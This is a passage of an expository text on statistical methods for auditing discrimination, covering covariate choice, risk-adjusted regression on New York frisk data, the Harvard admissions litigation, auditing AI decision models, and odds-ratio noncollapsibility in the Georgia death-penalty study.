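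Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the group's effect that passes through it. Suppose prosecutors sought death in 54% of white-victim murder cases and 26% of black-victim ones, with the difference due entirely to the victim's race, and juries then imposed it in half of the cases where prosecutors sought it, regardless of the victim's race. The death sentence rates would be 27% and 13%. A regression that controlled for the prosecutor's decision would show no gap, which would be correct for the juries but misleading about the system as a whole.

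A well-known dispute over a mediator concerns graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate than men. Bickel and colleagues compared applicants within each department, found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee, and attributed the overall gap to wider social biases. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) treats the choice of department as a mediator between sex and admission, and cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's warning that holding this choice constant is not always appropriate. One danger is that an unrecorded factor, such as the quality of earlier schooling, influences both the department people choose and their chance of getting in, which makes the choice of department a collider as well as a mediator.

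Controlling for a collider can distort an audit because it creates an association that did not exist before. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is highly skilled, though the data do not record skill. The employer interviews every man but only the skilled women. It then makes offers to 80% of skilled men, 40% of unskilled men and 60% of skilled women. An audit of the interviewees finds a 60% offer rate for both sexes, with 60 offers to 100 men and 30 offers to 50 women. Yet skilled women are 20 percentage points less likely to get an offer than skilled men, and only half as many women as men receive one. The audit misses this because the biased interview stage leaves a more skilled group of women, and their extra skill offsets the bias in the offers.

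Controlling for a proxy transfers some of the group's effect to the proxy. If the proxy matches group membership perfectly, the regression cannot separate their effects. Controlling for a tainted variable treats earlier discrimination as a justification, so the adjusted disparity is usually too small.

One covariate can fill several roles. Income may be a mediator, a tainted variable and useful evidence that someone can repay a loan. An auditor cannot identify the role from correlations alone, because a mediator and a confounder can produce identical tables, so they have to state how they think the data arose. If the investigators behind Georgia's parole board files described crimes against white victims in more vivid detail, the recorded aggravation would be tainted, even where the underlying fact was a legitimate reason for a death sentence.

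### Included-variable bias

Lawyers and statisticians have traditionally worried more about omitting covariates than about including too many. Included-variable bias comes from controlling for something that should not count as a justification. It is a particular risk in a "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for every available covariate except obvious proxies for the group.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrate the error with a simplified version of *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In that 1971 case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school degree for promotion. In the simplified version, half the employees are black and half are white, and half of all employees have a degree. Experience runs evenly from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to race or education. The company promotes nobody without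 a degree, and it promotes degree holders with a probability equal to their experience:

probability of promotion = experience × degree (1 for yes, 0 for no)

Suppose the correlation ρ between being black and having a degree is −0.4. Then 30% of black employees and 70% of white employees have degrees. Average experience is 0.5, so the company promotes 15% of black employees and 35% of white employees. A regression that controls for experience alone gives a race coefficient of ρ/2, or −20 percentage points. When the auditor adds the degree and its interaction with experience, the coefficient becomes exactly zero.

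US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision-maker acts with a discriminatory purpose, from disparate impact, where a policy harms a group without sufficient justification, whatever its purpose. The company in the example never looked at race, so the kitchen-sink regression's estimate of zero is correct as a test for disparate treatment. But the regression cannot detect the disparate impact, because controlling for degrees assumes that the degree requirement is justified. In a disparate impact case, the employer has to prove that justification. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a workable alternative would do less harm.

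Real covariates are rarely as clear-cut as the degree in this example. Education usually predicts job performance slightly. Controlling for it treats its entire effect on promotion as legitimate, however small its effect on performance, but leaving it out ignores a real difference between candidates.

### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel developed risk-adjusted regression to deal with this problem. The method suits decisions with a measurable purpose, such as lending to people who will repay. It has three steps:

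1. Use all the recorded covariates to estimate each person's risk, meaning the probability of the outcome that matters to the decision.
2. Regress the decision on group and estimated risk alone, so that the coefficient on group compares people at equal risk.
3. Calculate how much the disparity could change if the risk estimates were wrong, because the decision-maker may have seen things that the records omit.

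In this method, a covariate can justify a difference only to the extent that it predicts the relevant outcome. For example, a degree that slightly improved job performance would justify only a slight difference in promotion rates.

The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. US officers may stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk that person (pat down their clothes) if they suspect a weapon. The relevant risk was therefore the probability that officers would find a weapon if they frisked the person. The researchers estimated this risk from frisks among about a million stops in 2008 and 2009, then applied the estimates to everyone in the 1.2 million stops of the next two years, including people whom officers did not frisk.

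Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the odds ratios for being frisked, relative to white pedestrians.

| Held constant | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All covariates recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
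| Estimated risk, police precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

An auditor who reported only the regression that controlled for every available covariate would have found a small racial gap. The covariates included reasons that officers ticked on a form, such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded this reason at different rates for different races, but it was a poor predictor of whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for it meant treating frisks as justified even when they had little to do with safety.

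Adjusting for risk alone widened the raw gap, because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. Odds ratios from different models are not strictly comparable, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide, and Jung and colleagues now report the gaps in percentage points.

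A single coefficient also doesn't show how disparities vary with risk. Officers were more likely to frisk black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians at every level of risk. They frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black pedestrians when risk was low, but the reverse was true when risk was high. A claim about disparity between those two groups would therefore depend on how the auditor averaged over risk.

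In the third step, the researchers imagined a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. In a later version, they allowed the risk estimates to be wrong by 0.7 percentage points on average, a large error when the average risk is 1.7%. Errors of this size could have reversed the result in the precincts where almost everyone stopped was non-white, but the citywide result was more robust.

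### Biased outcomes and disputed purposes

Risk-adjusted regression depends on an accurate measure of the outcome, but many outcome records are biased. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence while on bail, but police catch half the offenders in group A and all the offenders in group B. The recorded rates are then 10% and 20%. A judge who jails more people from group B will appear to be responding to risk, and adjusting for the recorded risk will hide the disparity.

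Whether an officer finds a weapon is a better measure than whether he makes an arrest, because he either finds one or does not. But the data record this only for people officers frisked. If officers frisked those who gave evasive answers, and those people were more often armed, the model would overestimate the risk of people who had the same recorded characteristics but answered calmly. More data on frisked people cannot rule this out.

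*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) takes a different approach to unreliable records, treating each observed decision as a possibly distorted version of the unobserved decision the person deserved. The method assumes the distortion runs one way: the disadvantaged group never receives an undeserved approval, and the advantaged group never receives an undeserved refusal. It also needs an auxiliary variable that predicts what people deserve and affects the actual decision only through what they deserve. Under these assumptions, an analyst can estimate separately how often the disadvantaged group is wrongly refused and how often the advantaged group is wrongly approved. The assumptions are demanding. In a hiring study, somebody would have to argue that a variable indicates merit and has no other influence on employers, which again means arguing about what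 counts as legitimate.

People may also disagree about the decision's purpose. The New York analysis treats officer safety as the only legitimate reason for a frisk. A police department might argue that frisks in high-crime areas deter people from carrying weapons, which could justify frisking lower-risk people there. The fourth row of the table accounts for this argument by controlling for precinct and location, and a gap remains. But each justification an auditor accepts adds another covariate, which can reintroduce included-variable bias.

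In lending, the purpose might be profit. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. Loans to men and to black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, so by this measure those applicants were treated relatively favourably. The researchers traced the difference to the platform's underwriting model, which underestimated the credit risk of black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the error but violate the widely held principle that a lender should ignore both. A critic who thinks lenders have duties beyond profit could accept the study's figures and still reject its measure of fairness.

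The method has nothing to estimate for death sentences, because Georgia juries were deciding what a defendant deserved, and no later event shows whether they were right. Baldus and Woodworth could rank cases by how aggravated they were, but only by using past sentencing decisions. They therefore had to choose covariates based on Georgia law and on arguments about what makes one killing worse than another.

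### The Harvard personal rating

Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, accusing it of discriminating against Asian American applicants in undergraduate admissions. The group's expert, Peter Arcidiacono, and Harvard's expert, David Card, both economists, agreed on most of the data but disagreed about one possibly tainted covariate.

Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. The scale ran from 1 ("outstanding") to 6 ("worrisome personal qualities"). Card's regressions controlled for the rating, but Arcidiacono's preferred regression left it out. Arcidiacono also excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of staff and applicants on a special list kept by the dean or director, and Card disagreed with that choice. These applicants were mostly white and received large preferences.

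Each estimate in the table is the Asian American admission rate minus the white rate, in percentage points. All but the second come from City Journal's *How to Detect Discrimination*. The second is calculated from admission rates in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022).

| Applicants and controls | Gap |
|---|---|
| All applicants, no controls | −2.10 |
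| Without the special groups, no controls | +0.24 |
| Without the special groups, Arcidiacono's preferred controls | −1.02 |
| All applicants, with a separate model for each year | −0.79 |
| The same, with the personal rating added | −0.38 |

Removing the special groups reversed the raw gap, with 5.13% of the remaining Asian American applicants admitted, against 4.89% of the remaining white applicants. Arcidiacono's controls then reversed it again. White applicants outnumbered Asian American applicants by 42% overall, but Asian Americans outnumbered white applicants by more than 45% in the top tenth by grades and test scores. Given their qualifications, Asian American applicants should have had a clearly higher admission rate. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate the penalty at about 1 percentage point and calculate that removing it would raise Asian American applicants' chances of admission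 by about 19%.

Card argued for including the rating because it recorded something that Harvard valued and no other variable captured. His rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* argued that leaving it out was not justified. The *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant-Appellee* (2020), whose signatories included Janet Yellen and Robert Solow, supported him, arguing that researchers should exclude an available explanatory variable only if they have a compelling reason that doesn't depend on the results. If Asian American and white applicants differed in the qualities that the rating measures, a model without it would exaggerate the effect of race.

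Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that the applicant's race directly influenced the rating. Asian American applicants were stronger on the recorded characteristics that predict a high personal rating, yet every model of the rating showed a penalty against them. The only other rating with this pattern was the overall rating, in which Harvard openly considered race. They argue that accepting the personal rating as a control would give any employer or university a way to discriminate: "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group."

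This is strong evidence that the rating deserved scrutiny, but it does not prove bias. A regression of the rating on other characteristics can also omit something, such as the content of essays and recommendation letters, which Harvard's database did not fully capture. But the economists' rule against excluding variables gives too little weight to how the rating was produced. The admissions officers accused of bias assigned it, which was a reason to doubt it before anyone ran a regression. Harvard did not explicitly instruct its officers to disregard race in the personal rating until the summer before the trial.

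The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, found Card's model reasonable both with and without the personal rating. With the rating, the model showed no statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans, and in three of the six years the estimate slightly favoured them. Without it, the penalty was well below 1 percentage point. Burroughs ruled for Harvard, and an appeals court upheld the decision, as Harvard Magazine's *Appeals Court Rules in Harvard’s Favor in Admissions Lawsuit* reported. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, which ended the case without settling whether the personal rating was a proper control.

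Reporting both versions was sensible because they probably err in opposite directions. If the rating mixed real differences in personal qualities with bias against Asian Americans, controlling for it understated the penalty and omitting it overstated the penalty. The true penalty in Card's sample would then be between 0.38 and 0.79 points, provided the rest of the model was sound.

### People missing from the records

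An auditor can also control for something by accident when choosing cases. Police records cover only the people whom officers stopped, so every analysis of them holds the stop constant. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the white people in the records will on average have behaved more suspiciously. Comparing how police treated the two groups after the stop will then understate bias against minorities, and can even suggest bias against white people. The same problem arose with the interviewed job applicants, except that the police data contain no record of the people who were not stopped.

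Race affects whom police stop, so the stop is a mediator, and the data include only people who were stopped. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that extra controls often cannot correct for this selection, even when the aim is only to measure bias among the people stopped. Standard corrections need some information about the people police saw but did not stop, such as how many there were.

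A reanalysis of a study of force by New York police calculated how much the results would change under plausible rates of discriminatory stops, taken from earlier research. An analysis that assumed no bias in stops implied that racial bias led officers to handcuff 10,000 black and Hispanic civilians between 2003 and 2013. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These corrected figures depend on the assumed rate of discriminatory stops, so they are better evidence of how large the error can be than of the exact number of victims.

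Critics proposed a weaker assumption, called subset ignorability, under which ordinary regression would still work. It requires race to be as good as random among the people stopped, once the analyst controls for the recorded covariates. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to the critics, proves that if race affects stops in the way that worries Knox and colleagues, the assumption can hold only when omitted-variable bias exactly cancels the selection bias. An analyst would need a specific reason to expect this.

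The frisk study has the same limitation. Stopped white pedestrians were more often armed, which would be expected if police stopped minorities on less evidence, although officers may also have had other reasons for those stops. The study's odds ratios compare people after a stop, so they leave out any harm done by the stop itself. The Georgia data begin even later, at conviction, so no regression on them could show whether the victim's race affected who was arrested, charged or acquitted. A loan model's data similarly omit everyone who never applied, perhaps because the lender's advertising never reached them.

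### When the auditor knows every input

With human decision-makers, a regression that includes every available control can at least reveal something unknown. Georgia's prosecutors and jurors knew the victim's race, and the question was whether it influenced them. An effect that persisted after controlling for 230 variables was evidence that it did.

Now consider an AI model that receives a list of inputs X and does not receive race. Its output is a fixed function of those inputs, f(X). For any particular set of inputs x, the average output in each group is:

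average output for group A, given x = f(x) = average output for group B, given x

The adjusted disparity is zero by construction. This holds even if the inputs include a zip code that almost perfectly identifies race, or a rating from a racist supervisor. It also holds however large the raw disparity is. An audit that controls for every input correctly has only confirmed that the model did not receive race, which the auditor could have learned from the list of inputs. (As with the insurers' pricing formulas, an audit regression that fits poorly may still give a nonzero coefficient.)

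Suppose a lender's model adds up points for income, length of credit history and zip code, and group A scores 20 points higher on average. Income accounts for 8 points of that gap, credit history for 5 and zip code for 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the three inputs are uncorrelated within each group.

| Inputs accepted as legitimate | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income | 12 |
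| Income and credit history | 7 |
| All three | 0 |

The auditor can get any of these results from the same model and the same applicants. When the model's inputs are known, there is no hidden motive to discover, and the finding depends entirely on which inputs the auditor accepts as legitimate controls.

The paper that introduced risk-adjusted regression demonstrates this with artificial data based on the New York stops, in which frisks were generated by a formula that did not use race. The kitchen-sink regression found similar frisk rates for all groups. Yet among pedestrians equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, as for white pedestrians. The disparity arose because the formula relied on facts that tracked race better than they predicted weapons.

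Some AI systems never receive race as a separate field but can infer it. A language model that screens CVs may see an applicant's name, clubs and university. If the auditor holds the entire text constant, the measured effect of race is again zero by construction. The audit is informative only if the auditor decides which parts of the text may legitimately affect the score and lets the others vary.

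### Conditional demographic disparity and recent tests

European legal scholars have proposed a measure, conditional demographic disparity, that leaves courts to decide which explanatory attributes are legitimate. Demographic disparity exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison within each category of a legitimate explanatory attribute.

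In the first loan example, the lender refused 18 applicants from group A and 42 from group B. Group B therefore made up 70% of refusals but only 41% of approvals, a disparity of 29 percentage points. Within the high income band, group B accounted for 20% of both refusals and approvals, and within the low band it accounted for 80% of both, so the disparity conditional on income is zero.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* presents this measure as a magnitude for a judge to weigh, with no pass/fail threshold. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) sees an advantage in choosing the explanatory attributes case by case, since European courts also judge equality in context. The measure shows which attributes were chosen but doesn't help an auditor choose them. Trying every combination doesn't solve this problem, because ten candidate attributes give 1,024 combinations,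 and tests at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms on average even if the system were fair under all of them.

Huang and Hooker tie their test of insurance prices to a list of legitimate rating factors that the auditor specifies before the analysis. This prevents an expert from choosing controls after seeing the results, but an insurer that influences the list can still use it to justify large price disparities.

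Another option is to run the test with and without the controls. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does this for rankings, such as lists of job candidates. Its method, Condor, measures how strongly a ranking still depends on protected attributes after accounting for features relevant to the task, and combines this with a test without those controls. If the ranking depends on sex only in the test without controls, the supposedly relevant features account for the whole difference, and the auditor should examine them next.

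Sometimes the legitimate factor is itself the output of an AI system. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) compares how moderation software treats comments about or from different groups, and one of its tests includes only comments that a separate classifier labels as negative. If that classifier wrongly labels comments in one group's dialect as negative, the control is tainted in the same way as a biased supervisor's rating.

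*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) uses the data to help choose the features. It measures conditional mutual information, which is how much a person's group still reveals about the outcome once the features are known. A value of zero means that group adds nothing. In a simulation, the true value was zero for every feature set that contained the outcome's real predictors, but the estimates and the rate of positive tests still changed as the researchers added confounders. A low rate of positive tests therefore did not prove that group had stopped mattering. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the moral question of which features are legitimate, because a close proxy for race can bring the measure to zero just as a genuine qualification can.

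## Choosing a measure that can be compared across models

After choosing the legitimate covariates, an auditor usually wants to know how much of the raw gap they account for. For percentage-point gaps from a linear regression, the auditor can find this by comparing the estimates with and without the covariates, because the identity from the loan example splits the raw gap exactly. The same comparison can mislead with odds ratios because they are noncollapsible, which means that adding a predictor of the outcome can change them even if the predictor is equally common in both groups.

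### An odds ratio that moves without confounding

Suppose a hiring filter screens applicants from two equally large groups, A and B, and half of each group holds a certificate. From group B, the filter shortlists 5% of applicants without the certificate and 50% of those with it. Group A's odds of being shortlisted are four times as high in each case. Without the certificate, the odds are 0.053 for group B and 0.21 for group A, so the filter shortlists 17.4% of these group A applicants. With it, the odds are 1 for group B and 4 for group A, so the filter shortlists 80% of group A's certificate holders.

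| | No certificate | Certificate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A shortlisted | 17.4% | 80% | 48.7% |
| Group B shortlisted | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Odds ratio | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Risk ratio | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gap in percentage points | 12.4 | 30 | 21.2 |

The certificate is not a confounder here, because both groups hold it equally often. But a logistic regression on group alone gives an odds ratio of 2.5, and adding the certificate raises it to 4. An auditor who concluded that the certificate had been masking some of the bias would be wrong. The percentage-point gap doesn't have this problem. When people are split by certificate, the gaps are 12.4 and 30 points, which average to 21.2, the same as the gap for everyone.

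The overall odds ratio shrinks because it is calculated from averaged probabilities. Averaging pulls each group's odds towards 1, and it moves group B's odds more because they are further from 1. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) explains the same effect in terms of variance. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29, so adding a covariate that predicts the outcome increases the total variance and stretches the scale of every coefficient.

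Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, point out that adjusting for a covariate can change the odds ratio even in an ideal randomised trial of any size. In their example, the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, but a covariate spreads people's risks from almost zero to almost one, and the odds ratio for the whole population is only about 1.6. The gap between the two odds ratios is smaller when risks vary less. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), the untreated risks in the two subgroups are 50% and 91%, and an odds ratio of 5 within each subgroup becomes 4.1 overall.

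Noncollapsibility moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, according to *Rothman diagrams* (2023). If the odds ratio is 1 at every level of the covariate, and the covariate is equally common in both groups, the overall odds ratio is also 1. Noncollapsibility therefore distorts claims about how large a disparity is, or how much of it a covariate explains, more than claims about whether a disparity exists.

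Even when an outcome is rare overall, pooling cases with different risks can shrink the odds ratio. Suppose 90% of cases carry a risk of 0.1% and the other 10% a risk of 50%, so that about 5% end in the outcome. An odds ratio of 4 within each group of cases would fall to 1.7 when the groups are pooled. Georgia's death sentences were distributed similarly. About 5% of defendants received one, but the risk was near zero for most and very high for a few.

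### What the fall from 9.3 to 4.3 can tell us

Schuster and colleagues split the change in a logistic estimate into two parts. They use a third figure, the marginal odds ratio, which compares the groups after balancing the covariates between them but without putting the covariates into the outcome model. On the logarithmic scale:

raw − adjusted = (raw − marginal) + (marginal − adjusted)

The first bracket measures confounding and the second measures noncollapsibility. In simulations covering 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect size, the two parts sometimes reinforced and sometimes offset each other.

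In the Georgia data, confounding and noncollapsibility probably moved the odds ratio in opposite directions. White-victim killings were more aggravated on average, so controlling for aggravation lowered the odds ratio. But the same covariates strongly predicted death sentences, so adding them also raised it through noncollapsibility. If the marginal odds ratio had been 2.5, for example, removing confounding would have lowered the figure from 9.3 to 2.5, and noncollapsibility would have raised it from 2.5 to 4.3. The published estimates don't include the marginal odds ratio, so the split is unknown. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the 39 covariates "explained" 5.0 of the 9.3, or any other share based on the two odds ratios.

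The linear estimates are a better guide. The race-of-victim effect was 17 percentage points with only the defendant's race held constant and 6 with 230 covariates, so the nonracial covariates accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap. That share is approximate because the gap differed between kinds of case and each regression weights those cases differently. *Rothman diagrams* describes such variation as a much more serious threat than noncollapsibility when researchers use changes in an estimate to detect confounding.

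The Georgia study's sampling design does not make its odds ratio collapsible. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) shows that collapsibility depends on how researchers choose the comparison cases. The study's odds ratio estimates a risk ratio, which is collapsible, if they draw those cases from everyone at the start of the period. If they draw them from people who had not experienced the outcome by the end, it estimates a true odds ratio, which is not collapsible. Baldus and Woodworth used the second design, taking nearly all the death sentences and a share of the cases with other outcomes.

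Schuster and colleagues also apply their split to real data on cholesterol and high blood pressure in 349 people. The odds ratio was 2.46 before adjustment for physical activity, 2.53 after ordinary adjustment and 2.69 after balancing. They attribute the difference between the last two figures to noncollapsibility, but in their simulations ordinary adjustment gave the larger effect. Physical activity also barely predicted blood pressure. Chance or a poor balancing model is a more likely explanation, so the split needs a margin of error before anyone relies on it.

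### Measures that keep their meaning

One remedy is to turn the logistic model's results back into probabilities, a procedure called standardisation or G-computation:

1. Fit the logistic model with group and all the covariates.
2. Predict the probability for every case as if it belonged to group A, leaving its other covariates unchanged, and average the predictions.
3. Do the same as if every case belonged to group B.
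4. Subtract or divide the two averages, which are called standardised risks.

With n cases, and xᵢ for the covariates of case i, the difference is:

average marginal effect = (1/n) × Σ [ p(A, xᵢ) − p(B, xᵢ) ]

For a two-group comparison, the average marginal effect and the difference in standardised risks are equal. In the hiring example, the standardised risks are 48.7% and 27.5%, a difference of 21.2 percentage points, whether or not the model includes the certificate.

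Standardisation assumes that the model describes the outcome correctly, including any interactions, and that both groups contain comparable cases. Without comparable cases, the predictions are extrapolations. The average gap also depends on which cases are included. If 90% of applicants held the certificate, it would be 28.2 points under the same filter, so the gaps from two models are comparable only if they are averaged over the same cases. In a sample like Georgia's, each case also needs its sampling weight.

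Inverse probability weighting achieves the balance by weighting each case by one divided by its estimated probability of being in its actual group, given its covariates. Comparing the weighted groups then gives the marginal effect. The method requires a correct model of group membership, and it becomes unstable when some combinations of group and covariates are rare. Only 64 of Georgia's 809 white defendants had black victims. With the defendant's race as the only covariate, each of those 64 cases would have a weight of about 12.6, and the two death sentences among them would count as 25.

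Analysts who prefer a ratio can use the risk ratio. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights that combine the subgroup risk ratios into the overall one, and prove that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. In the hiring example, the overall risk ratio of 1.8 lies between the subgroup values of 3.5 and 1.6. *Regression and Causality* (2020) recommends estimating an adjusted risk ratio by Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the risk. The usual version assumes the same risk ratio at every level of the covariates, which is false for the hiring filter.

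The Karlson-Holm-Breen method, which three social scientists published in 2012, stays on the odds-ratio scale. The analyst regresses a covariate Z on group and keeps the residual R, the part of Z that group does not predict. Two logistic models follow:

full model: log odds = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × Z

reduced model: log odds = c₀ + c₁ × A + b₂ × R

Both models contain the same information and fit the data equally well, so the scale stays the same. The change in the group coefficient is then:

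c₁ − b₁ = b₂ × (difference between the groups in Z)

This has the same form as the linear identity. In the hiring example, the groups don't differ in Z, so the odds ratio is 4 in both models and the method correctly finds no confounding. But the raw odds ratio was 2.5, so a "share explained" calculated from the starting value of 4 is a share of a total that doesn't appear in the raw data. The method also assumes that the full logistic model is correct. Schuster and colleagues describe rescaling methods like this one as approximate for logistic regression.

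### How 4.3 times the odds became 4.3 times as likely

Baldus presented the 4.3 as a multiplier of the odds. In the US Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the majority described a death sentence as "4.3 times as likely" when the victim was white. A dissenting opinion also used the phrase "more than four times as likely", citing the exhibit of logistic results. Both sides therefore read an odds ratio as a risk ratio.

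The error continued after the case. The Equal Justice Initiative's *The Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp* (2022) uses the phrase "more than four times as likely". *Inferring and Explaining*, a textbook, repeats the 4.3 and attributes it to a model with over 200 variables, though the model had 39. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* refers to odds, but says they were higher because McCleskey was black and his victim was white. The 4.3 concerns only the victim's race, and the same model's figure for black defendants was 1.1.

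Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio causes little error in mild cases, where death sentences were rare, but it overstates the effect in more serious ones. With an odds ratio of 4.3, a 14.4% risk becomes 42%, which is only 2.9 times as high. A footnote in the majority opinion gives observed death sentence rates for cases of middling seriousness of 34.4% with a white victim and 14.4% with a black victim, a risk ratio of 2.4.

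The Texas Observer (1988) reported the effect in terms of risk, saying that 55% of defendants in white-victim cases would not have been sentenced to death had their victims been black. The figure makes sense only as a share of the defendants who were sentenced to death. Read that way, it matches the linear estimate, since 6 percentage points is 55% of the 11% death sentence rate in white-victim cases. Without those 6 points the rate would have been 5%, so a white victim made a death sentence about 2.2 times as likely. This estimate depends on the 230-covariate model being right, but it is far safer for a newspaper to print than the odds ratio of 4.3.

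### Disparities at different levels of aggravation

A single average can hide large differences between cases, whichever measure is used. In Georgia, the race-of-victim gap was close to zero in the mildest cases and often wide among the 500 most aggravated. Baldus divided those 500 into eight levels. No one was sentenced to death at the two lowest levels, while 88% were at the highest. Stroup and colleagues give the counts for black defendants at the levels in between.

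| Level | White victim | Black victim | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 18 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 15 | 23 |
| 5 | 9 of 26 | 2 of 12 | 18 |
| 6 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 13 | 26 |

Baldus linked this pattern to the liberation hypothesis from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 book *The American Jury*. It holds that improper considerations matter most when the facts leave the decision-maker a real choice. Woodworth put McCleskey's case in this range and estimated the gap there in three ways, getting 18, 22 and 23 points. The statewide average of 6 points was therefore a poor guide to the risk McCleskey faced.

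Logistic regression produces a similar pattern automatically. With a constant odds ratio of 4.3, the gap is 3 points when the starting risk is 1%, 35 points when it is 30%, and 7 points when it is 90%. Woodworth's 23-point estimate came from logistic probabilities, so it cannot confirm the hypothesis on its own. The counts in the table are better evidence because they don't assume a constant odds ratio, though they are small and the levels come from a regression.

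Forrester was not convinced that the hypothesis applied. In another exhibit, Baldus had ranked all the homicides into eight levels and found a gap of 9 points at level six, little at level seven, and 27 points at what the opinion calls level nine, presumably the eighth and highest. The disparity seemed to be in the worst cases rather than the middle ones. The record also did not show which 14 factors Baldus had controlled for.

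The exhibits conflict less than they seem to. Only 39% of defendants at the top level of the full ranking received a death sentence, so the outcome there was far from settled. If the eight levels were about equal in size, the top one represented about 310 defendants and nearly all of Georgia's death sentences. The ranking of the 500 worst cases subdivided much of this group, and the wide gaps appeared within the group.

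Forrester also questioned whether the middle range existed only because the model was incomplete. If a fuller model could predict almost every outcome, few cases would really be close calls. Katz fitted five models to the first 100 cases in the Procedural Reform Study. As the number of covariates grew from 6 to 31, R-squared rose from 0.26 to 0.95, and nearly every prediction moved towards 0 for life sentences and 1 for death sentences. The prediction for one life-sentence case fell from 0.50 to 0.08, and the prediction for one death-sentence case rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

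But a model with 31 covariates and 100 cases can fit those cases well without predicting any others. Even 31 columns of random numbers would give an average R-squared of about 0.31. Katz's 0.95 is much higher, but he had hundreds of variables to choose from, and he chose the 31 because they seemed likely to predict McCleskey's outcome. He should have tested the equation on cases he had not used to fit it, and Forrester does not mention such a check in his account.

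Forrester had a stronger objection about McCleskey's own position. The 39-variable model gave McCleskey a score of 0.52, but it left out his reported boasting about the killing. From Woodworth's chart, Forrester concluded that a boasting variable worth 0.15 would have moved McCleskey to a point where the model showed no race-of-victim gap. An estimate for one level of seriousness is therefore reliable for a particular case only if the score places that case at the right level.

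### Too many covariates for 128 death sentences

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of covariates a model can support depends mainly on how many cases have the rarer result. Georgia had 128 death sentences, or 3.3 per covariate in the 39-variable model and about 0.6 in the 230-variable one. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 per covariate, which would allow 12 covariates. The rule is crude, since rare or overlapping covariates need more data, but both models fall far short of it.

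A shortage of events risks overfitting and also tends to push logistic coefficients too far from zero, which exaggerates odds ratios. Sometimes no finite estimate exists. At level 4 in the table, no black defendant with a black victim was sentenced to death, so the odds ratio for the victim's race would be infinite. Linear regression would still give a finite estimate, but it can predict probabilities above 1, as when one of Katz's models gave McCleskey a score of 1.03.

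Correlated covariates (multicollinearity) make the shortage worse. Killing a police officer appeared to raise the chance of a death sentence by 23 percentage points. When Baldus separated the cases by whether the defendant had killed to avoid arrest, the effect was 4 points in cases with that motive and −3 points in the rest. The two factors occurred together so often that Baldus could barely distinguish their effects with the available data.

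In a linear regression, overlap with other covariates multiplies the variance of the race-of-victim coefficient by:

1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the victim's race that the other covariates account for. A share of 75% would quadruple the variance and double the standard error. More than 100 variables in the Georgia data were significantly related to both the victim's race and the sentence, and Forrester concluded that nobody could state the racial effect precisely. His criticism of the precision is fair, but overlap among the included covariates does not by itself create a racial effect. Baldus also ran a factor analysis, which combines overlapping variables into a smaller number of composites, and Burford, the state's expert, acknowledged that this reduces the problem.

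Penalised regression is a more modern remedy. It chooses the coefficients that maximise:

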